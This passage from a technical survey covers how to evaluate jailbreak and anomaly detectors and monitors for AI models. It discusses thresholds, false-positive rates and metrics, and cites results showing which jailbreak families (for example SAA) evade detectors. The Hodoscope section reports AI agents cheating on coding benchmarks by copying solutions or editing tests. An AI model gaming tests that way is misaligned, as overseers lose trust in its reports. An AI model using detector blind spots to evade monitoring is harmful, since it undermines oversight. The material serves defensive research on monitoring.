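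The researchers trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images, and first tested it on the other 20% and a set of attacks. They then added two new kinds of benign input to the test, text-only instructions and medical images with questions, without retraining the detector. In the table, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, and recall is the TPR.

| Benign test data | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
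|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image questions | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| The same, plus medical images and text-only instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

The medical images were the main problem. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.158 for the attacks and 0.099 for the familiar benign inputs, so they looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks.

Precision fell partly because the second test had more benign inputs, which produce more false alarms even at the same FPR. AUROC doesn't depend on the number of benign inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the new inputs are harder to tell from attacks. Recall also changed, although the detector was the same and only the benign data were supposed to differ. This suggests that the two tests used different thresholds.

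The paper also shows how good the easy test can make a detector look. A Mahalanobis distance fitted only to benign activations of LLaVA, a vision-language model, had an AUROC of 0.994 when the benign test inputs came from MM-Vet, as the trusted set did. This is the first comparison in the two-by-two design, and a pure novelty detector would also pass it.

### What malicious examples add

The researchers then gave JailDAM examples of attacks, a technique called outlier exposure. They trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and used the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors as the score. They ran both versions on a harder test with several benign and malicious sources, including an attack type absent from training.

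| Version | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign data only | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| With malicious examples | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |

The new version ranks inputs much better, but at the chosen thresholds it mostly improves by catching more attacks, and it still flags almost a quarter of the benign inputs. The researchers chose thresholds to balance several measures of accuracy, so a stricter threshold could trade some of the extra detections for fewer false alarms. The new version also counts as supervised, because it learned from about 1,000 malicious examples.

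Representational Contrastive Scoring, the method that the paper proposes, applies the same idea to activations. One version measures the Mahalanobis distance $D$ from an input to each benign and each malicious training dataset and computes

$$s(x) = \min_{\text{benign}} D(x) - \min_{\text{malicious}} D(x)$$

An unfamiliar but harmless image might be at a distance of 9 from the nearest benign dataset and 10 from the nearest malicious one (the numbers are invented). It would look suspicious if judged only by its distance from benign data, but subtracting the second distance from the first gives it a score of −1. An attack at distances of 9 and 6 would score 3. On LLaVA, the version that uses both distances had an AUROC of 0.986 in the harder test, with an average FPR of 15%.

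The same subtraction can hide a new kind of attack, because an attack that is far from everything in training also gets a score near zero. When the researchers tested their method on conversations that turn harmful gradually, it failed until they added examples of such conversations to the training data, though five to ten were enough for a large improvement. Training on malicious examples can therefore reduce false alarms on harmless novelty but reintroduce the risk of missing attack types that weren't in the training data. A comparison needs to test detectors on both harmless novelty and withheld anomaly types.

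### The same problem in language models

Chen and colleagues found a similar failure with a dictionary detector on text-only models. The detector groups safe examples by their SAE features and scores an input by its distance from the nearest group's center. Across six models, its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 when the safe test inputs resembled the training data. When they added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, and was below 0.5 on three models.

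The team then corrected the scores with a few labels. Harmful inputs tended to fall into a few of the groups and new harmless inputs into a few others, so rescaling each group's scores could lower those of the harmless inputs. Using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data for this correction raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99, about as high as a supervised probe's in the same test.

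Both sets of labels affect whether the comparison is fair. The harmful examples count toward the label budget, and the harmless ones come from the same two sources as the test inputs. The result shows that a defender can correct for harmless novelty after noticing it. Testing on a third kind of harmless text, absent from the correction data, would show whether the detector handles novelty that nobody has noticed yet.

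*Trust The Typical* (2026) claims the opposite, that a guardrail modeling only safe text generalizes across domains and languages and greatly reduces needless refusals. The two findings may be compatible, because a broader trusted set leaves fewer harmless inputs unfamiliar. A researcher could test this by expanding the trusted set step by step and measuring the FPR each time on benign sources still missing from it.

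### Thresholds from curated prompts on real traffic

Choosing a threshold involves the same problem, because the calibration set determines what counts as an unusually high score. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, so that about 5% of such prompts would exceed them. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which real users had typed into a chatbot. The table shows the realized FPR for MTK, the jailbreak detector with 800 malicious references, and for the linear probe trained on the same references. The last two columns give the probe's average detection rate over twelve jailbreak families before and after the team reset its threshold on real prompts.

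| Model | MTK: realized FPR | Probe: realized FPR | Probe: detection, Dolly threshold | Probe: detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 0.954 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 0.880 | 0.683 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 0.765 | 0.506 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 0.765 | 0.403 |

The supervised probe exceeded its 5% false-positive budget on all four models, so labels did not protect it from a change in the benign data. Recalibration lowered MTK's realized FPR to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell from 0.965 to 0.570 on Llama-2 and from 0.933 to 0.742 on Llama-3. Much of the apparent detection had depended on thresholds that would have flagged real users far too often.

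Recalibration also changed which method looked better. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK detected slightly more attacks on Llama-2 than the probe did (0.965 against 0.954), but with the ToxicChat thresholds it detected clearly fewer (0.570 against 0.705).

Chance could raise the false-positive rate (FPR) to about 9% with 200 calibration prompts, but it can't explain the rates in the table, which are all higher. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. The FPR also exceeded 5% for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations.

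Part of the cause may be that Dolly also supplied 300 of the benign references for MTK and the probe. The team removed prompts that appeared in both sets, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the references. These prompts therefore scored lower than real prompts, which made the threshold too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because a simple baseline that measures how unpredictable the text is and uses no references had an FPR between 12.2% and 17.4% on ToxicChat.

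A stricter threshold does not reliably prevent false alarms on harmless novel inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. The raised threshold produced no false alarms on 192 calibration cases, but on 192 legitimate tasks with new wording and formats, it produced 15 with one model and 69 with another. Raising the threshold also cut detection with the first model from 11 of 19 cases to 1.

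### How few prompts a threshold rests on

With 200 calibration prompts and a target FPR of 1%, only two prompts may score above the threshold. Its position therefore depends on the third-highest score, and a few odd prompts can move it a long way. If calibration and future prompts are independent draws from the same traffic, the threshold's true FPR will be between about 0.4% and 3.1% for nine out of ten calibration samples. With 10,000 prompts, 100 may score above the threshold, and the range narrows to 0.85% to 1.18%.

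Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the smallest calibration set that can support a target at all. The strictest threshold a defender can take from $m$ benign scores is the highest of them. That threshold is too low if all $m$ scores happen to fall outside the top share $\alpha$ of future benign scores, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, the defender needs

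$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the defender needs at least 29 independent benign examples for an FPR of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. With only 200 prompts, even a threshold at the highest score would have an FPR above 1% in 13% of samples. A threshold that high may also catch few anomalies. More examples let the defender choose a lower threshold with the same confidence.

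The examples also have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one request give much less information than ten requests from different users. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that operate a web application, the calibration data contained many recorded steps but only 23 independent task templates. This was too few even for a 10% target, so Gao set no threshold and reported no detection rate.

Even a large enough calibration set doesn't guarantee that the threshold will work on other traffic. In another of Gao's tests, agents that used tools received hidden instructions, and 100 independent calibration cases were enough for a 10% FPR target. On 75 separate test cases, the realized FPR was between 18.7% and 20.0%. An FPR of 18.7% or more would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring if both sets had come from the same distribution, so they probably came from different ones.

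Researchers must also decide what counts as one false alarm. For each task, Gao counted one alarm if any of ten attempts set off the monitor. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of setting off the monitor and the attempts are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will set it off at least once. A threshold calibrated on single prompts can therefore be far too low for a monitor that interrupts whole conversations.

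### Setting a fair threshold

A fair comparison gives all the methods the same calibration set but lets each have its own threshold, because their scores are on different scales. The researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Collect benign traffic like the traffic in actual use, and keep it separate from the data used for fitting, tuning and references.
2. Divide it into a calibration set and a test set, with all inputs from one user or conversation on the same side. If possible, take the test set from a later period.
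3. Choose the target FPR and check that the calibration set has enough independent examples to support it.
4. Set each method's threshold on the calibration set, then leave it unchanged.
5. Report the realized FPR and TPR on the test data, with a separate FPR for each kind of benign input.

The last step is necessary because detectors calibrated on the same data can have very different error rates. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors for vision-language models. They set thresholds for most methods on the same validation data, allowing at most 0.1% false alarms. On the test data for the Phi-3.5 model, their own detector flagged 0.5% of benign texts and 11% of benign images. A version of Representational Contrastive Scoring flagged 32% of the texts and 9% of the images, and another method flagged every benign input.

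The version of Representational Contrastive Scoring still had the better F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on that model (0.91 against 0.87). A reader who saw only the F1 scores would not know that one method flagged a third of harmless texts and the other almost none. When realized FPRs differ this much, the researcher can also compare the methods at thresholds that give them all the same FPR on the test data. This shows which method ranks the inputs better near that rate, but a defender could not have known those thresholds in advance.

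Real traffic may also contain anomalies that nobody has found. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calibration prompts are attacks, and a detector gives them the 100 highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the prompts then flags only attacks, so its false positive rate on that set is zero and it is stricter than the researcher intended. A worse detector, which mixes the attacks with normal prompts, would get a threshold closer to the target, so undiscovered attacks put the better detector at a disadvantage. Reviewers can remove attacks before calibration, but the attacks they find count toward the label budget.

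## Metrics for rare events

After setting a threshold, a defender still needs to know what share of the detector's alarms will be real. This depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are anomalous in use. Most test sets have a far higher proportion of anomalies than real traffic does, so the share of alarms that are real can be much higher in testing than in use.

### How many alarms are real

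Suppose that one million prompts include 100 anomalies, and that a detector has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.40 and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.01. It flags 40 anomalies and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal prompts. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore 40 out of 10,039, or about 0.4%. For a base rate $\pi$, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

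Catching all 100 anomalies at the same FPR would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR to a tenth of its value would raise it to 3.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector can produce only 40 false alarms, which is an FPR of 0.004%, or one normal prompt in 25,000.

| Base rate | Precision at TPR 0.40 and FPR 1% | FPR at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 0.40% |
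| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8% | 0.040% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.40% | 0.0040% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.040% | 0.00040% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It assumes one million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If its TPR drops to 0.70 at the same FPR, precision falls only to 58%, so false alarms matter much more than misses for precision.

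Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson also questions the low false-alarm rates in one evaluation, because the developers had trained their systems on data very similar to the test data.

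Low precision matters less if an alarm only triggers a step that uses few resources, such as the larger classifier that checks what Anthropic's production probe flags. Precision matters most at the step where handling an alarm takes many resources.

Accuracy is useless at these base rates. In the example with 100 anomalies, a program that never flags anything classifies 99.99% of the prompts correctly, while the detector classifies only 98.99% correctly.

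### Two detectors under different metrics

The choice of metric can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. The million prompts now contain 50 anomalies of each of two types. A probe trained on one type scores all 50 anomalies of that type above every normal prompt, but ranks the other 50 at random. A density detector scores both types as somewhat unusual. For each type, the share of normal prompts that score higher than a given anomaly is spread evenly between 2% and 10%.

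| Metric | Probe | Density detector |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| AUPRC, if half the test set is anomalous | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC, if 1 in 10,000 inputs is anomalous | 0.50 | 0.0007 |
| Partial AUROC, up to an FPR of 1% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Partial AUROC, up to an FPR of 20% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Precision at an FPR of 1% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |
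| Anomalies among the 200 highest scores | 50 | 0 |

AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, but most of that range is irrelevant to a defender who can't accept an FPR above 1%. The density detector has the higher AUROC, even though about 20,000 normal prompts score above its highest-scoring anomaly.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR (also called recall) across all thresholds. AUPRC depends on the share of anomalies in the test set. The density detector has the higher AUPRC on a balanced test set, but when anomalies are rare, its AUPRC is close to zero and the probe's is 0.50. A researcher with a balanced test set can estimate AUPRC for rare anomalies by calculating precision at each threshold from the TPR, the FPR and the expected base rate, rather than from the counts in the test set.

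Partial AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen FPR limit. In the table, the area is divided by that limit, which gives the average TPR over the range. The two rows show that changing the limit can change which method scores higher. Some software instead rescales the area so that random scores give 0.5, and a paper should state which version it uses.

TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of anomalies a defender would catch at a given rate of false alarms, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. But it describes only one threshold. The density detector has a TPR of 0.00 at an FPR of 1%, yet it catches every anomaly at 10%.

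Precision at the expected base rate is the fraction of alarms that reviewers can expect to be real. Defenders rarely know the base rate, so researchers should calculate precision for several plausible values. They should also report the true positive rate, because a detector that flags only one obvious anomaly has 100% precision even if it misses all the others.

Hits within a review budget, the last row of the table, is the metric closest to what a team of reviewers experiences. The result applies only to the budget, traffic volume and base rate at which it was measured. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes a related measure, ROC50, which counts the anomalies found before the fiftieth false alarm.

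Either method can win, depending on the metric, so researchers should choose their main metric before they see the results. For a monitor of rare events, that should usually be the true positive rate at a false positive rate the defender can tolerate.

### The argument over precision-recall curves

Many papers state that AUPRC is better than AUROC when one class is rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots. When normal inputs vastly outnumber anomalies, readers of a ROC plot see an FPR close to zero and wrongly assume that most alarms are real. A precision-recall plot shows the share of alarms that are real directly. A random detector has an AUPRC equal to the share of anomalies in the test set, so an AUPRC of 0.50 is no better than chance on a balanced set but well above the chance level of 0.09 on a set with one anomaly per ten normal inputs.

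ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information for a given test set. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is never below another's, neither is its precision-recall curve. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross. In an example with 20 anomalies and 2,000 normal inputs, one detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038. The first detector has the higher AUPRC because it ranks more than half of the anomalies near the top.

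McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the usual claim is wrong and that the real difference lies in which mistakes each metric weighs most. If $t$ is the score of a randomly chosen anomaly, $E_t$ is the average over all anomalies, and $P(s > t)$ is the share of all inputs that score higher than $t$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,E_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right]$$

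Few inputs score higher than $t$ near the top of the ranking, so dividing by their share gives false alarms there more weight. For example, ten test inputs might be ranked from most to least suspicious as A A N A N N A N N N, where A is an anomaly and N a normal input. The AUROC is 0.83, and so is the average of the precision at each anomaly's position, a common estimate of AUPRC. Swapping either the third and fourth inputs or the sixth and seventh corrects one misordered pair and raises the AUROC to 0.875. The first swap raises the AUPRC estimate to 0.89, while the second raises it only to 0.85.

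McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest scores matter, and AUROC when the intended use is unknown or misses are very harmful. They reason that a defender who fears misses will set a low threshold, so mistakes lower in the ranking matter most. Monitors for rare, dangerous anomalies don't fit either case well. Misses are very harmful, but the threshold has to be high because reviewers can't read 1% of all traffic. Since the defender knows roughly which FPRs reviewers can handle, measuring TPR at those rates makes more sense than choosing between two averages over the whole curve.

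AUPRC can also favor groups in which anomalies are common. In simulations by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Selecting models by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group much more than within the 1% group, and in the more realistic version it made the ranking within the 1% group worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives and showed this bias more clearly when the rates differed more. A researcher who tunes a monitor by AUPRC could therefore get one that works best on the product or language where attacks are most frequent.

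Careless citation helped spread the belief that AUPRC is always better. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong source was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for rare classes but not the area under it.

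Joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines can greatly overstate the area under it, because precision does not change linearly between points. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives among more than 56,000 inputs, in which the detector has only one measured point between the ends of the curve. Straight lines give an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct value is 0.031.

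### Twelve jailbreak families at a fixed false-positive rate

The gap between AUROC and TPR is large in real detectors too. Tehabsim and colleagues measured both for MTK, the jailbreak detector with 800 malicious references, after setting its threshold on real user prompts to target a 5% FPR. Each table cell gives the rounded AUROC followed by the TPR as a percentage. The family names refer to published jailbreak methods and collections.

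| Family | Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 500 | 0.94 / 11% | 0.92 / 0.2% | 0.98 / 100% | 0.85 / 3% |
| Zulu | 500 | 0.90 / 3% | 0.98 / 75% | 0.96 / 69% | 0.87 / 11% |
| AutoDAN | 500 | 0.97 / 94% | 0.98 / 96% | 0.93 / 11% | 0.96 / 74% |
| nanoGCG | 500 (42 on Llama-2) | 0.91 / 43% | 0.99 / 95% | 0.98 / 88% | 0.99 / 92% |
| DrAttack | 500 | 0.92 / 58% | 0.96 / 86% | 0.93 / 12% | 0.96 / 79% |
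| IJP | 80 | 0.98 / 96% | 0.98 / 94% | 0.99 / 94% | 0.94 / 73% |
| JailJudge | 500 | 0.90 / 55% | 0.98 / 88% | 0.92 / 55% | 0.92 / 51% |
| PAIR | 500 | 0.94 / 77% | 0.96 / 83% | 0.98 / 91% | 0.94 / 73% |
| TAP | 50 | 0.94 / 80% | 0.98 / 92% | 0.96 / 82% | 0.95 / 82% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5) | 19 | 0.95 / 74% | 0.95 / 68% | 0.91 / 37% | 0.87 / 53% |
| PAP (GPT-4) | 44 | 0.95 / 68% | 0.96 / 73% | 0.94 / 59% | 0.87 / 48% |
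| PAP (Llama-2) | 37 | 0.92 / 24% | 0.92 / 41% | 0.86 / 32% | 0.85 / 27% |
| Mean | | 0.94 / 57% | 0.96 / 74% | 0.94 / 61% | 0.91 / 55% |

On Llama-2, MTK has a higher AUROC on SAA prompts than on JailJudge prompts (0.942 against 0.895), but it detects only 11% of SAA prompts, compared with 55% of JailJudge prompts. In 7 of the 48 combinations of family and model, the AUROC is at least 0.85 but the TPR is below 0.20.

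If the scores of SAA prompts and normal prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 0.72 at an FPR of 5%. The actual TPR is only 0.114, at a realized FPR of 0.054, because the SAA scores lie close together just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the FPR reaches 0.076 adds only 11 false alarms among 500 benign prompts but raises the TPR to 1.000. By contrast, Tehabsim and colleagues describe the failure on SAA for Llama-3 as a stable miss.

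The 500 SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which may partly explain why their scores are so similar. The team therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK caught a similarly small share of these, 11% on Llama-2 and less than 2% on Llama-3 and Vicuna. When the team removed the jailbreak text from the prompts, MTK caught 94% of the same requests on Llama-2 and 97% on Llama-3.

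AUROC is still useful for diagnosing why a detector fails. On Llama-3, the linear probe trained on MTK's references had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA, so changing the threshold would not help much. MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on the same prompts, so it separates most of them from most normal prompts, but not from the few percent of normal prompts that look most suspicious.

### The supervised probe and the other detectors

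Tehabsim and colleagues also compared MTK and the linear probe with three other detectors. GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. Windowed perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and is the only one of the three that doesn't use gradients or activations. The table gives the mean TPR over the twelve families at target FPRs of 1% and 5%.

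| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.125 / 0.570 | 0.174 / 0.742 | 0.160 / 0.608 | 0.369 / 0.554 |
| Linear probe | 0.363 / 0.705 | 0.416 / 0.683 | 0.286 / 0.506 | 0.188 / 0.403 |
| GradSafe | 0.220 / 0.697 | 0.200 / 0.646 | 0.178 / 0.350 | 0.213 / 0.410 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.079 / 0.488 | 0.012 / 0.085 | 0.008 / 0.094 | 0.268 / 0.529 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.171 / 0.252 | 0.160 / 0.233 | 0.123 / 0.213 | 0.085 / 0.121 |

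At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, no internal detector had a mean true positive rate (TPR) above 0.416, although mean AUROCs reached 0.962. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 240 alarms from a detector with that TPR and FPR would be real.

At a 1% target FPR, the probe did best on three models, but on Vicuna it did worse than the other three internal detectors. At 5% it led only on Llama-2. The team warns that the table is not a ranking, because they had to port GradSafe to every model except Llama-2 and used their own adaptation of HiddenDetect. The realized FPRs also differ. On Vicuna, at the 1% target, MTK flagged 10 of 500 benign prompts and the probe flagged 6, which may explain part of MTK's lead over the probe. Since MTK, GradSafe and the probe all use labeled malicious examples, the results can't show how a supervised probe compares with a detector that has no labels.

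A detector with a low mean AUROC can still outperform others at a low false positive rate (FPR). On Llama-2, perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.574, against 0.935 for MTK, yet at an FPR of 1% it caught more attacks on average (0.171 against 0.125). On three of the models, it caught every SAA prompt at that FPR, while the internal detectors caught almost none. A researcher who selected methods by mean AUROC would have discarded the only one that detected this family of attacks.

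### Ranking inputs for human reviewers

Some detectors don't need a threshold, because people start with the most suspicious input and read down the list until they run out of time. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) measures how soon such a list leads to a discovery. Its tool monitors the actions of AI agents rather than activations, but the measure works for any detector that ranks inputs.

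Hodoscope compares groups of actions, such as those of different models on one benchmark. A language model summarizes each action, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector. Hodoscope projects the vectors onto a two-dimensional map and prioritizes actions in regions where the group under review is denser than the others. It also favors actions far from those already selected, so that reviewers see varied behavior.

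The rank to first hit is the position of the first action that is itself misbehavior. Zhong and colleagues measured it on three coding benchmarks where agents had cheated by copying solutions from a project's version history or editing the tests.

| Benchmark | Misbehaving actions | Rank to first hit: Hodoscope | Rank to first hit: random order | Hits in top 20: Hodoscope | Hits in top 20: random order |
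|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The rank of the first anomaly a detector finds is hard to interpret without the expected rank under random ordering. If $K$ of $N$ inputs are anomalous, that expected rank is $(N+1)/(K+1)$, roughly one divided by the base rate. For 100 anomalies in a million prompts, it is about 9,900. A detector that ranked its first anomaly 500th would be about 20 times better than chance but still too slow for most review teams.

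The measure also leaves out everything after the first hit. On SWE-bench, Hodoscope found its first case almost ten times sooner than a random order did, but only about twice as many cases in the top 20. The smaller gain is partly deliberate, because the tool moves on to other kinds of behavior. The ranks count only actions from the group known to contain the misbehavior. On Commit0, which had 15 models, a reviewer who took one action from each model in turn might have to read up to 15 actions to reach the one at rank 1.

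Zhong and colleagues also tested a standard clustering method as an outlier detector. They chose its cluster size using the true labels, as they disclosed, so its results are an upper bound on its performance. Even so, it needed 87 actions on SWE-bench, more than a random order did. Using the labels this way is fair for showing that a rival method is weak, but not that it is strong.

These results come from misbehavior that made up at least 1% of the actions in a group. Zhong and colleagues caution that a behavior seen in only one run may not form a visible cluster.

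Researchers evaluating a detector on activations should record the rank of the first hit separately for each anomaly type. In the invented example with two types, the probe's first hit is at rank 1, but with either method, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 prompts to find the first anomaly of the type missing from the probe's training data.

### Uncertainty when events are rare

Gao's formula for the smallest calibration set, rearranged, also gives an upper limit for a measured FPR. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ independent benign prompts, the largest FPR consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

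$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 500 prompts, this is about 0.6%, or roughly 6,000 false alarms per million prompts. In the opening example, half of the alarms are real when the FPR is 0.004%. To show that the FPR is below that level, a researcher would need about 75,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

When there are few false alarms, researchers should use an exact binomial interval, because the usual formula (the estimate plus or minus two standard errors) gives a zero-width interval when there are none. Five false alarms in 500 prompts give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The linear probe's TPR of 0.416 on Llama-3 came with two false alarms in 500, which gives a 95% interval for its FPR from 0.05% to 1.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that range corresponds to a precision between 0.3% and 8%, ignoring uncertainty in the TPR.

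TPRs for single families can be just as uncertain. MTK caught 14 of the 19 prompts in the smallest family on Llama-2, a TPR of 0.737 with an interval from about 0.49 to 0.91. The SAA result on the same model is based on 500 prompts but depends heavily on the threshold, so an interval that treats the threshold as fixed would be far too narrow. A better method is to resample the calibration prompts as well as the test prompts and set a new threshold each time.

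The largest uncertainty usually comes from the choice of anomaly types. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculating the result. They note that these intervals don't cover jailbreak strategies outside the test. If the twelve families are a sample of all the jailbreaks a defender might face, the researcher should first draw twelve families with replacement and then draw prompts within each.

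For MTK on Llama-2, the mean TPR across families is 0.570. The spread between families gives a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.77. Treating the families as fixed and considering only the number of prompts would give a standard error of about 0.015. Even the interval based on the spread between families is probably too narrow, because the families are not independent. For example, three of the twelve are versions of PAP, and a researcher could count them as one.

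To compare two methods, the researcher should apply each resample to both and record the difference in TPR. Types that are hard for both methods then add less noise to the comparison. With only three or four types, resampling helps little, so it is better to show the result for each type.

A comparison should also report the result for the worst type alongside the mean. MTK's mean TPR at 5% is between 0.55 and 0.74 on the four models, but its lowest family TPR is between 0.002 and 0.108. Attackers who can try several methods will settle on one that works, so the result for the worst type better indicates how well a detector protects against them. For accidental anomalies, an average weighted by how often each type occurs is more relevant.

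When a detector is tested on many types of prompt, its worst result is partly due to chance. If its true TPR were 0.50 on each of twelve types, with 19 prompts per type, the lowest measured TPR would be about 0.31 on average. Tehabsim and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a family as a failure only if it has at least 50 prompts.

### A reporting table

A comparison that fills in every row below gives readers what they need to judge whether it was fair.

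| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Defender | Who the defender is, what has already happened, and which labels could exist before the anomaly |
| Anomaly labels | Number per anomaly type for each method, including references, feature selection, tuning and choice of seed |
| Substitute labels | Number and source, listed separately from labeled anomalies |
| Normal data | Size and source of the trusted set, and any other data used to train a dictionary or flow |
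| Activations | Layers and token positions that each method uses |
| Access to test inputs | Online or offline; if offline, the batch size and its share of anomalies |
| Split | How anomalies were grouped into types, which types were held out, and how duplicates were removed |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried per method, and the data used to choose between them |
| Calibration | Source, period and number of independent benign examples, and the target FPR |
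| False alarms | Count, realized FPR and exact interval for each kind of benign input, including harmless novelty |
| Detection | TPR at the target FPR for each anomaly type, with the number of examples, the mean and the worst type |
| Ranking | AUROC for each type, to separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold |
| Expected use | Precision at several plausible base rates, and the number of alarms per day |
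| Human review | Hits within the review budget, and rank to first hit for each type beside the random baseline |
| Uncertainty | Spread over redrawn labels, references and calibration sets; interval for the difference between methods, resampled over types and examples |
| Upper reference point | Result of a probe trained on labels the defender could not have, marked as unavailable |
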